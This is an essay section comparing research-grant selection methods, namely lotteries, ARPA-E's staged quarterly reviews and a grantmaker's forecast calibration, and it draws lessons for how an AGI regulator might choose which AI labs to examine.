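Because scores are such a poor guide to which good proposals are best, some funders have stopped ranking the good ones. Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers only identify the top 20% and let NIH choose among them at random or according to its priorities. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* calls such a scheme a partial lottery. In 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand became the first major funder to adopt one. For its Explorer Grants, reviewers remove the weak proposals without ranking the rest, and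 the council draws lots to decide which of those to fund.

The Swiss National Science Foundation uses lotteries more sparingly, to choose among applications near the funding line that a panel can't otherwise separate. *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* reports that panels drew lots for only 8 of 134 applications. Some panel members had reservations at first, but acceptance grew. In New Zealand, most applicants also agreed with using a lottery.

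In 2022, the British Academy began a trial that awards its small grants of £10,000 in the humanities and social sciences by lottery among all applications that meet a quality threshold. It hoped this would save assessors time and leave less room for unconscious bias. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reports that many more scholars from ethnic minorities have applied and won since then, and that rejected applicants accept the outcome more readily. The British Academy's *promising results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* warns that later rounds may go differently, and a full evaluation is still to come.

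These results are about who applies and how people feel about losing. They don't show whether the winners do better research than a panel's favourites would have. But if scores are close to useless for choosing among good proposals, a random draw shouldn't do much worse than a panel.

### Funding in stages

Funders can also make a rough choice at the start and correct it later. ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for risky energy research, reviews its projects every quarter and can change their goals, cut their budgets or stop them. According to the National Academies' *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, programme directors rate a project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed a major "go/no-go" milestone and may not recover.

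| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

The agency can stop projects but seldom does. Of 440 completed projects, 25 ended early, nearly all with a red rating. A third of red projects had a better rating three months later, which is a good reason not to stop red projects automatically. For the same reason, an AGI regulator should keep track of struggling companies. If AGI projects recovered at the same rate, one in 20 red projects would be fully on track by the next quarter.

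*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) found that ARPA-E's staff changed projects often and responded more to poor results than to good ones. Projects whose time or budget staff had cut were less likely to produce early results than others that ended up a similar size. Staff may have correctly identified the weaker projects, but losing time and money could also have held those projects back. An AGI regulator would have to respond more to good results than to poor ones, because an unexpected run of good results is the reason to scrutinize a project more closely.

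ARPA-E staff also have unusual freedom when choosing projects. Outside experts score every proposal, but a programme director recommends which ones to fund. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, examined 1,216 proposals and 165 completed projects. They estimated that 55% of the completed projects would not have been funded if the agency had picked the proposals with the highest average scores. Directors tended to pick proposals that at least one reviewer rated very highly, and a low score from another reviewer made no clear difference to their choice.

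The low-scoring projects did about as well as the others on publications, patent applications and signs of commercial interest. The one clear exception was that projects with a very low score from at least one reviewer were less likely to lead to a patent application. These are early measures, and Goldstein and Kearney couldn't see what the rejected proposals would have achieved. But choosing by individual judgement did no obvious damage, and it funded more of the ideas that reviewers described as creative.

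### A grantmaker's own predictions

Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, has checked its staff's forecasts against outcomes. Staff can attach predictions to a grant recommendation, such as a 70% chance that the recipient will have employees in two more European countries by a certain date. Prieto (2022) reports in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* that staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022 and had marked 743 of them true or false. About 51% of those 743 had come true.

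The overall Brier score was 0.217, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. We can split a Brier score into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + b × (1 − b),

where b is the share of predictions that came true. To find the resolution, sort the predictions into groups by their stated probability and take the average squared gap between each group's success rate and b. It is a measure of discrimination, and with b near one half it can range from 0 to 0.25. The grantmaker's resolution was 0.037, so its score works out at roughly 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250. Calibration was therefore very good, while discrimination was modest. The groups' success rates typically differed from the overall 51% by about 19 percentage points.

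Calibration was weakest at the extremes. Predictions that averaged 6% came true 12% of the time. Those above 90% came true only slightly more than half the time, though there were only eight. A factor of two is a small error for most grants, but if a dangerous project is twice as likely to succeed as predicted, its expected harm is also twice the estimate. These data cannot show how large the error would be for odds of one in a thousand.

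The record may also make the staff look more accurate than they are. They usually scored their own predictions, chose what to predict, and hadn't yet scored 487 that were overdue. But they typically spent only seconds or minutes on a forecast, so they might do better with more effort. GiveWell ran a similar check on 198 of its grant forecasts. It thought its score was reasonable but that it still had a lot of work to do.

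### When one miss is too many

A funder needs to find only some of the best projects, so it can miss others and still support plenty of good research. Fang and colleagues calculated that if NIH could fund only half the grants in their sample and chose by score, a grant in the top half for citations would have a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% if NIH chose at random. A safety examiner who ranked 119 neolabs equally well, and had time for only half of them, could have about a 42% chance of missing the one that was going to build AGI.

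Rejection also affects grant proposals and AGI projects differently. Boudreau and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers abandon between a third and a half of the projects that funders turn down, whereas an AGI company carries on whether or not anyone examines it. The danger from a neglected project therefore remains, but examiners can later see what the projects they passed over have built and learn how good their choices were, which NIH mostly can't do.

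The way ARPA-E's directors treat enthusiastic reviewers suggests a safety rule of examining a project closely if even one reviewer is seriously worried. Suppose five reviewers look at each project independently, each with a 40% chance of recognising a dangerous project and a 5% chance of raising the alarm about a harmless one.

| Alarms needed for a close examination | Dangerous projects caught | Harmless projects examined, out of 119 |
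|---|---|---|
| One | 92% | 27 |
| Two | 66% | 3 |
| Three | 32% | fewer than 1 |

Averaging the reviewers' opinions is much like waiting for three alarms. That suits someone trying not to waste money, but anyone who must avoid a miss should accept the 27 unnecessary examinations. The catch rate would be lower in practice, because reviewers who share a blind spot about novel techniques would tend to miss the same projects.

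### When projects don't want attention

Grant applicants send a detailed plan, answer questions and accept quarterly reviews because they want the money, and ARPA-E can stop paying anyone who doesn't cooperate. AGI projects have no such reason to help a safety examiner. Some will welcome a visit that might impress investors, but others will say as little as they can. A regulator could still review projects in stages, but it would need the legal power to demand reports. It would also need to check them, since a company that wants to avoid scrutiny can describe a breakthrough as a minor improvement.

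Lotteries need less cooperation, because a draw requires only a list of names. They may even work better for inspections than for grants in one respect, because a company will probably object if a regulator singles it out as dangerous, and random selection doesn't imply that it is.

The draw should work differently, though, with all 119 neolabs put in a random order and the regulator working through the list. At 24 visits a year, the regulator would visit every one within five years. If it instead picked 24 afresh each year, about 32% would have had no visit by then. Companies near the front of the list would know, once visited, that they had years until their next turn, so the regulator should keep a few visits for surprise returns. As with grants, a draw makes sense only among projects that look about equally risky, so OpenAI and a student project shouldn't have the same chance of a visit.

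Scoring examiners' predictions requires no cooperation from the projects. Nobody can test a forecast that a company has a one-in-a-thousand chance of building AGI, but examiners could predict nearer events, such as whether a neolab will have matched the best model of a year earlier by the end of 2027, or whether it will have lost half its founding team by then. Someone other than the forecaster should decide which predictions came true. There would be little reason to trust examiners who did badly to rank the same companies by their chances of building AGI. Good results would be weaker evidence, since an examiner who predicts ordinary progress well might still fail to foresee a breakthrough.
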